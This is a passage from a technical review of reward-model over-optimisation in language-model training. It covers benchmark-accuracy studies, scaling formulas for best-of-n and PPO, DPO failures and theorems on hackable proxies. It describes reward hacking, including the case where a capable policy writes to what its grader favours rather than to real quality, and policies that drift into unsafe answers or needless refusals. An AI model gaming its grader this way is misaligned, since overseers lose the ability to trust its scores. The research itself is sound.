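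After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had designed one of them to be accurate and slow. A second experiment, with public reward models, showed that high variance was not enough on its own. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much.

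The table also shows that accuracy can mislead when the test responses don't come from the policy. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate of the five on that dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, got no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own responses. Their reward models were all trained on the same responses and differed only in label noise, so there was little reason to expect any of them to be more accurate on one source of responses than another.

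*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar failure with language models trained as judges. Judges trained on responses from a model weaker or stronger than the policy got better at judging such responses but did not improve results on the downstream task.

### When benchmark scores fail to carry over

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it performs in best-of-*n* sampling. They took 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, and had 113 reward models pick the best one on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores and results had a correlation of 0.87. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the choice of reward model hardly mattered.

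The results were different with reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of their own reward models to train the same language model with PPO and averaged its scores on nine tasks. The language model's average before this training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the policy's model line, familiar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
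| The same, with deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built from the policy's model line, unfamiliar prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but the policies differed by at most 1.2 points after PPO, and higher-scoring models had no consistent advantage. Very low scores did predict bad results, and the worst reward model left the policy 16 points worse than before training.

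Malik and colleagues found the same difference between best-of-*n* and PPO with other benchmarks, and changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove it. They don't establish why PPO works poorly with a reward model built from a different language model than the policy. One possible cause is that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built from. Another is that best-of-*n* only chooses among the original policy's responses, whereas PPO changes the policy, which may then produce responses that the reward model scores less reliably. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model rather than downloading the finished reward model.

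### Which errors do the damage

Recent studies mostly confirm that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of the results of reinforcement learning. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They measured the reward models' accuracy on the prompts used in training, against the same gold reward they used to judge the policies. This should have made accuracy a better predictor, but its rank correlation with the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

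Their explanation is that some ranking errors are harmless and others even help. If a reward model scores a bad response too high but still below the policy's average score, training will usually make that response less likely. An error on a response the policy almost never writes also has little effect at first. However, the proof covers only a limited amount of training, and the maximum probability it allows for such responses shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. It therefore doesn't rule out a long run eventually finding a rare, badly overrated response.

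A reward model's error can help when a mediocre response is much more common than an excellent one. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre response 10% of the time and an excellent one 0.1% of the time, and their scores are 1.5 and 1.7 points above average. Their logits initially rise at rates of 0.15 and 0.0017. The policy comes to write little besides the mediocre response, and learning stalls. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a very low score prevents this, although an accuracy test would count that score as a mistake wherever it reversed a ranking.

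Shang and colleagues therefore tried a version of accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. It usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

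On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave a poor reason for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, it might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply to someone upset about a failed presentation, but only because the reply used bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement can learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy correlated with policy performance at 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of choices that were right for a good reason correlated with it at 0.92 to 0.96. The higher correlations need replication with more reward models, because several of those compared were the researchers' own, and an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, decided which reasons were good.

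Benchmarks for individual users' preferences also predict policy performance poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three of them and found rank correlations with PPO results between 0.03 and 0.37. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that larger reward models produced better policies, but that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. The policy's answers grew longer with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

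The clearest contrary result comes from robotics, where *RoboReward* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and how well simulated robots learned to handle objects. But it measured accuracy by the average error in estimating a robot's progress on its task. Unlike pairwise accuracy, that measure depends on the size of the scores. Progress in moving an object is also much easier to define than the helpfulness or harmlessness of a reply.

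For language models, a developer has good reason to reject a reward model with low accuracy, and to use one with high accuracy for best-of-*n* with a moderate number of samples. Before using one for reinforcement learning, the developer also needs to know how well it distinguishes better from worse responses by the policy to be trained, and whether people still prefer that policy's responses as their reward scores rise.

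## How does true quality change as a policy is optimised harder?

In most experiments, a policy's true quality rises at first, levels off and then falls. Peak quality is higher when the reward model is larger or was trained on more comparisons. Researchers have fitted simple formulas to this curve, but they nearly always measured quality with a stronger reward model instead of human judges.

### The first measurements

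In an early study using human judgements, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting point than others, and labellers compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

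Two years later, Bai and colleagues ran their split-half test, in which a second reward model also scores the policy. They tested policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two reward models' average scores agreed until a policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust to this optimisation. When Bai and colleagues trained small policies against equally small reward models, the policies eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter one.

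A gap between the two scores does not prove that quality fell, because the policy may still have improved, but by less than its training score indicated. The two models can also share errors, so their scores can agree and still be wrong.

In the same runs, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training, so quadrupling the divergence doubled the gain. Bai and colleagues explain that a small change to a policy's probabilities changes its average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often, and they score 1 and 0. Raising the better response's probability from 50% to 55% adds 0.05 to the average reward and gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats. Raising it to 60% instead adds 0.10 and gives a divergence of 0.020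 nats.

This line describes the proxy reward, so it cannot show where true quality turns down.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

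With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ mostly governs the early gains, and $\beta$ governs how quickly further optimisation erodes them. Each combination of method and reward model has its own constants. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

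Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-*n*, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-*n*, the gain peaks at 0.8 when $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. The table converts numbers of samples to KL divergence with the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

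| Responses sampled | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

For reinforcement learning, if $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gain in true quality peaks at 0.74 when $d = 7.4$, or 55 nats. It falls to 0.50 by 200 nats and to zero by about 400.

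Under both formulas, stopping too early loses less true quality than going too far. At half the value of $d$ where true quality peaks, best-of-*n* has 75% of its maximum gain, while at twice that value it has none. For reinforcement learning, the figures are 85% and 61%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should aim below it.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve a policy and to damage it. KL is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods, and the peaks at 4 and 55 nats do not mean that reinforcement learning tolerates more optimisation. The methods look more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reaches a higher peak in gold reward.

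Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL values for best-of-*n* are also only upper limits. If a policy writes only two responses to a prompt, equally often, always returning the better one gives a KL of 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples.

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000 samples. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the starting point, so it cannot hold very close to that point, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so the curves predict a policy's true quality better than they predict how misleading its score will be.

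The averages also hide a lot of variation between prompts, and quality need not rise to a peak and then fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) state a theorem that true reward under best-of-*n* has at most one turning point. It would therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

The theorem needs an extra condition, because it fails for some relationships between proxy score and true quality. Let $u$ be a response's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and suppose its true quality is $u - 1.28u^5 + 0.66u^{30}$. Average true quality under best-of-*n* falls from 0.34 with 2 samples to 0.19 with 20, then rises to 0.37 with 1,000. The theorem holds when a response's true quality has at most one turning point as its proxy score increases.

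Khalaf and colleagues also found that true quality rose and then fell as they optimised harder against trained reward models. They used small proxies with 44 million parameters, an established reward model as the gold standard, and 12,600 responses to each prompt. In some runs they deliberately corrupted a quarter of the preference labels.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the improvement was regular enough to predict. For best-of-*n*, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly with the number of parameters in the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew.

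Small changes in $\beta$ matter because it appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.09 raises the best possible gain from 0.74 to 0.93 and moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats.

More recent experiments with AI judges also found a benefit from size. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two short stories. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters supplied the labels and rated the policies. Among judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first, the largest produced the best 4-billion-parameter policy, so it can help to use a judge larger than the policy it trains. When the judges reasoned first, however, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

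More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not raise the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially.

Reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs performed about equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, whether they reached that loss through size or through data. Gao and colleagues call this weak evidence. The result is compatible with the finding that accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality, because these reward models shared an architecture and learned from the same kind of data, so they had fewer ways to differ.

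Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by optimising policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy was therefore no better at exploiting the reward model, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

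Raychev and colleagues saw something different with judges that reasoned first. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps, their 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, and the two smaller ones after about 460, near the end of the run. The two studies measured different things, since the number of steps does not measure how far a policy has moved. A larger policy might peak after fewer steps simply because it changes faster. However, Gao and colleagues' larger policy moved less at each step than their smaller one, so speed may not be the whole explanation.

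### How far more data can help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

They assume that each possible response has an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant, so $p = 1$ means that every comparison is useful for every prompt. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and limits the policy to a KL divergence of $K$, the gain over the starting policy is at most

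$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ reflects how rare excellent responses are. To give only the best 0.1% of its original responses, a policy must move about 7 nats, and those responses are only a few standard deviations above average. The limit from $M$ reflects how few responses the data cover. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a typical prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields only average quality in expectation. At best, the policy finds the best relevant response in the data.

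The two proofs end with the same calculation. Write $L$ for either $K$ or $\log(1+2pM)$. For every positive number $t$, Aouad and colleagues show that

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{L}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2L}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2L}$. Both limits apply, so the smaller one sets the bound.

A developer can get within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of this upper bound when both $K$ and the amount of relevant data are large. To do so, the developer compares every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their complete order, and then chooses the best relevant one. Noisy labels do not change the form of the result.

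More data therefore raises the limit only slightly. With $p = 1$, going from 300,000 to 3 million comparisons raises the data limit from $5.16\sigma$ to $5.59\sigma$, an increase of 8.3%. Replacing the exact expression with $\log M$ gives 8.7%. Extra data helps somewhat more if prompts overlap little. With $p = 0.01$, the same tenfold increase raises the limit by 12%.

To test the predicted shape, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then used each proxy for best-of-*n* on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any *n*.

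They fitted four curves, each with two adjustable constants, to these peaks. The table gives the share of variation each curve explained. For the noisy labels, they chose each preference at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
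| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they barely separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. In statistical tests, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but there was no significant difference for the smallest. Either way, each additional comparison adds less than the one before. The fitted curves also include a free constant, so the measured gain need not grow by the same 8.3% as the theoretical limit.

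The theory fits the experiment less well than these figures suggest. It assumes that comparing two responses gives no information about a third, but a reward model is useful because it generalises to responses nobody compared. The experiment also increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest dataset therefore covered only two prompts, and the curve reflects the benefit of more varied prompts as well as more comparisons.

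Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies. Their largest best-of-*n* corresponds to 8 nats, so with $p = 1$ the KL limit would be smaller than the data limit above roughly 1,500 comparisons. The gains they saw beyond that point fit the theory only if prompts overlap much less, or if real proxies fall well short of the bound. The bound also levels off when $K$ grows beyond the data limit, whereas real policies get worse. It is the most any policy could achieve with the data, so it cannot explain why a policy optimised against a flawed score loses its earlier gains.

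### The same curve without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and related methods train a policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They raise the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. DPO's loss for one pair is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

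where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. The policy never searches for responses that a fixed model scores highly, so one might expect it to avoid over-optimisation.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that quality rose and then fell as policies moved further from the starting model. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two similar methods, each with seven strengths of penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to those in the dataset. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies were often at their best after training on only a quarter of the data. The researchers saw a similar rise and fall for a different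 language model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so these results support a rise and fall in win rate without favouring either formula.

The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant. In direct methods, the policy's own probabilities also act as its reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise. The result therefore need not conflict with their other finding, that policy size hardly matters.

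Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss not determining how much probability the policy gives each response. If training halves the probability of both responses in a pair, $z$ and the loss stay the same. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones that no rater saw. In a simple case, the data contain one vote for response A over B, one for B over A, and nothing about C. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B minimises the loss, but so does one that gives both the same tiny probability and almost always writes C.

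Later papers report the same weakness in these methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that, on the same kind of summarisation task, existing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes over-optimisation as a known problem with DPO that can leave a model worse than it was before training.

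### When the gold model is wrong

The difference between a gold reward model and a person can matter a lot, as one of Gao and colleagues' own examples shows. They asked a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a small proxy reward model to pick from increasingly large sets of answers.

| Responses sampled | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
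| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, which the proxy had selected by the tenth sample. The gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge, so by that measure quality was highest at 30,000 samples, though most people would say it peaked at 10.

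Errors that the proxy and gold models share are the more serious problem, because they can hide a decline. If both models overrate long answers, for example, a policy's measured quality will keep rising after people start to like its padded answers less. Shared errors are likely, since the proxies learn from the gold model's labels and often come from the same family of language models. A larger proxy may also score better partly because it imitates the gold model more closely, including its mistakes. Gold-model curves could therefore show quality peaking later than it does. Stiennon and colleagues found the decline with human labellers too, so the decline itself is real.

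Raychev and colleagues checked their gold judge against a different AI judge. According to the gold judge, judges that answered directly usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned first. The second judge preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of these settings, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's policy opened with the same line, even at the point where the gold judge rated that policy highest. A judge that compares two stories at a time is unlikely to detect this repetition.

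The gold models in these experiments also produce a single overall score, so their curves do not show whether helpfulness or harmlessness declines first. The two could peak at different points, as the components of Moskovitz and colleagues' reward did. A policy's gold score could therefore still be rising after its answers have become less safe or it has started refusing reasonable requests.

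## Why does selecting for a high score also select for errors?

A response can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest scores favours both. The harm depends on which responses are overrated. If the reward model is equally likely to overrate good and bad responses, optimisation usually still improves the policy, though more slowly than the scores rise. If it overrates a few bad responses enough to put them at the top, strong optimisation makes the policy worse, no matter how rarely it produced those responses at first.

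### Noise slows improvement without reversing it

In the simplest model, which Gao and colleagues use as a starting point, the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both follow normal distributions, the average quality of responses with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

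If quality and noise have equal variances and zero means, each is expected to contribute half of the score, so a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2 and an expected noise of 2. If both variances are 1, a response with quality 2 and noise 2 is about 55 times as likely as one with quality 4 and no noise, because two moderately high values occur together more often than one extreme value does.

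The table applies the formula to best-of-*n* sampling, again with variances of 1.

| Responses sampled | Average score | Average quality | Quality with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The score overstates quality by a factor of two, and the noise makes quality about 30% lower than it would be with a perfect reward model. But quality never falls as the score rises, because the formula is a straight line with a positive slope. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately for noise that stays within narrow bounds. Since true quality in their experiments rose and then fell, they conclude that noise of this kind cannot fully explain the results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that independent noise can cause a decline if very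 large errors are common enough.

Ordinary noise also has a remedy in principle. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in designing AI agents, suggests using Bayes' rule to replace each score with the expected quality given that score. This correction changes which response is chosen only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one response scores 4 with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 3 with a noise variance of 0.25. Their expected qualities are 2 and 2.4, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice.

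Aouad and colleagues prove a general version for their model of comparison data. If the proxy reward equals the expected true reward given the data, then every policy's average proxy reward equals its average true reward, however hard the developer optimises. A reward model fitted in the usual way doesn't have this guarantee, because it outputs one best-fitting score and doesn't shrink that score towards the average when there is little evidence.

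### How a rare error takes over

The decline needs errors that go with low quality. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. The policy starts by writing a good response (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model also responds to a spurious feature, such as a confident tone, and computes

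$$r = 0.6 \times \text{quality} + 0.4 \times \text{feature}$$

To use simpler figures than Gans's, suppose the feature is 1 for the poor response and 0 for the others. The scores are then 0.54 for the good response, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the poor one.

When the starting policy writes two different responses, this reward model ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because nearly all such pairs consist of the good response and the mediocre one. The table shows the optimal policies under the KL-penalised objective, which Gans describes as exponential tiltings of the starting policy. A lower $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

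| $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Poor | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 28% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mostly replaces the mediocre response with the good one, since both are common. The poor response also becomes more likely, but it starts out so rare that this hardly matters. Once the mediocre response has almost disappeared, the score can rise further only if the poor response replaces the good one. The odds of the poor response against the good one rise from 1 to 24 before training to 1 to 9 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and to 6 to 1 when $\beta$ is 0.02.

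One equation locates the turning point. As $1/\beta$ increases, average quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score *among the current policy's own responses*:

$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[\text{quality}] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(\text{quality},\, r)$$

In the example, the covariance is positive at the start and reaches zero when $\beta$ is about 0.09. In the model with normal noise, it never reaches zero, because tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance. A test on the starting policy's responses measures the covariance only at the beginning of training.

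Gans also works out the general case, where the score gives quality $q$ a weight of $\alpha$ and a spurious feature $s$ the rest. Optimisation then multiplies the probability of responses with quality $q$ by a factor proportional to

$$e^{\alpha q/\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta} \,\big|\, q\big]$$

If the feature is unrelated to quality, the second term is the same for every $q$ and cancels. Quality then improves as it would under a perfect reward model with weaker optimization. If poor responses have more of the feature, the second term gives them more weight, and it can outweigh the first term as $\beta$ falls.

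Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe the turn geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces and sharp edges, which is a triangle when there are three responses. Training moves the policy through this shape to raise the proxy reward, and if the proxy is reasonable, true reward rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary and can only move along it, where raising the proxy reward may lower the true reward. In Gans's example, the boundary is the edge of the triangle where the mediocre response has a probability of zero.

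### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy and observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the mechanisms behind it into four kinds, which Gao and colleagues then applied to reward models.

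| Kind | What goes wrong | Example with a reward model | Can quality fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is quality plus noise | Careless labels leave random errors in the scores | Not if the noise is independent and rarely extreme |
| Extremal | Score and quality go together only within the usual range | Longer answers were better in the training data, so the score keeps rising with length far beyond it | Yes |
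| Causal | A feature accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds words but no information | Only if the feature does harm itself |
| Adversarial | The policy manipulates the measurement | A capable policy works out what its grader favours and writes for the grader | Yes |

Causal and extremal effects can involve the same feature, such as length. Best-of-*n* chooses among answers that the policy wrote in its usual way, so the longer ones it picks will often also be more informative. Reinforcement learning can teach the policy to lengthen its answers directly, without making them more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look much like noise in their data, with quality rising more slowly than the score. But padding also wastes the reader's time, so a policy that keeps adding it could make its answers worse.

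"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the decline in true reward in its experiments mainly to extremal effects. In its formulas for true reward, it interprets the gap between the slope of the proxy score and $\alpha$ as reward lost to noise, and $\beta$ mostly as reward lost by leaving the range of the training data. This fits its finding that $\beta$ shrinks as reward models grow, since a larger model might extrapolate better. However, no experiment in the study tested this interpretation by varying noise and extrapolation separately. The paper also considers its models too weak for adversarial strategies, and warns that the fitted curves might break down for policies capable of them.

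*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A developer can estimate noise from ordinary responses, for instance by collecting several labels for each pair. But ordinary responses contain little evidence about how the score behaves on responses the policy doesn't yet write.

### Can any imperfect proxy be safe?

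Several theorems suggest that the problem goes deeper than careless training. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when raising a proxy reward can *never* lower the true one. They call two rewards hackable if there is any pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

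where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average rewards a policy earns under each. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Some imperfect proxies pass this test when the choices are limited. For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable because, although the robot may neglect the kitchen, no increase in proxy reward can leave the owner worse off. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

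A language model assigns probabilities to responses, so a proxy can rank every response correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of possible policies includes every small adjustment of some policy's probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a proxy gives them 1, 0.6 and 0. The proxy ranks the responses correctly. But a policy that writes the best response 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time has a higher true reward than one that always writes the middle response (0.55 against 0.5), and a lower proxy reward (0.55 against 0.6). For a single prompt, the only proxies that avoid every such reversal are the true reward multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, and rewards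 that are the same for every response.

Considering only policies with nearly the highest reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because those sets also contain all the small adjustments. Skalse and colleagues found that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each situation. If they do, any proxy that distinguishes between them ranks them either exactly as the true reward does or exactly backwards.

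Someone who trusts reward models can accept these proofs but reject their definition of "hackable", which a proxy meets if it reverses the order of even one pair of policies. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, the reversal lowers the true reward by 0.05 points, and a policy fully optimised for the proxy still always writes the best response. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackable rewards need not lead to hacking, which they noted in 2022 that developers had usually managed to avoid. They advised treating a learned reward as a way to produce a candidate policy, which developers should then check before deploying it.

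*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts with a proxy that correlates with true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and counts a policy as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy. By that definition, Gans's policy is hacking when $\beta$ is 0.02 but not when it is 0.05, although quality has already passed its peak at 0.05. The test therefore misses policies that have lost only part of what they gained from training.

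### Features the score leaves out

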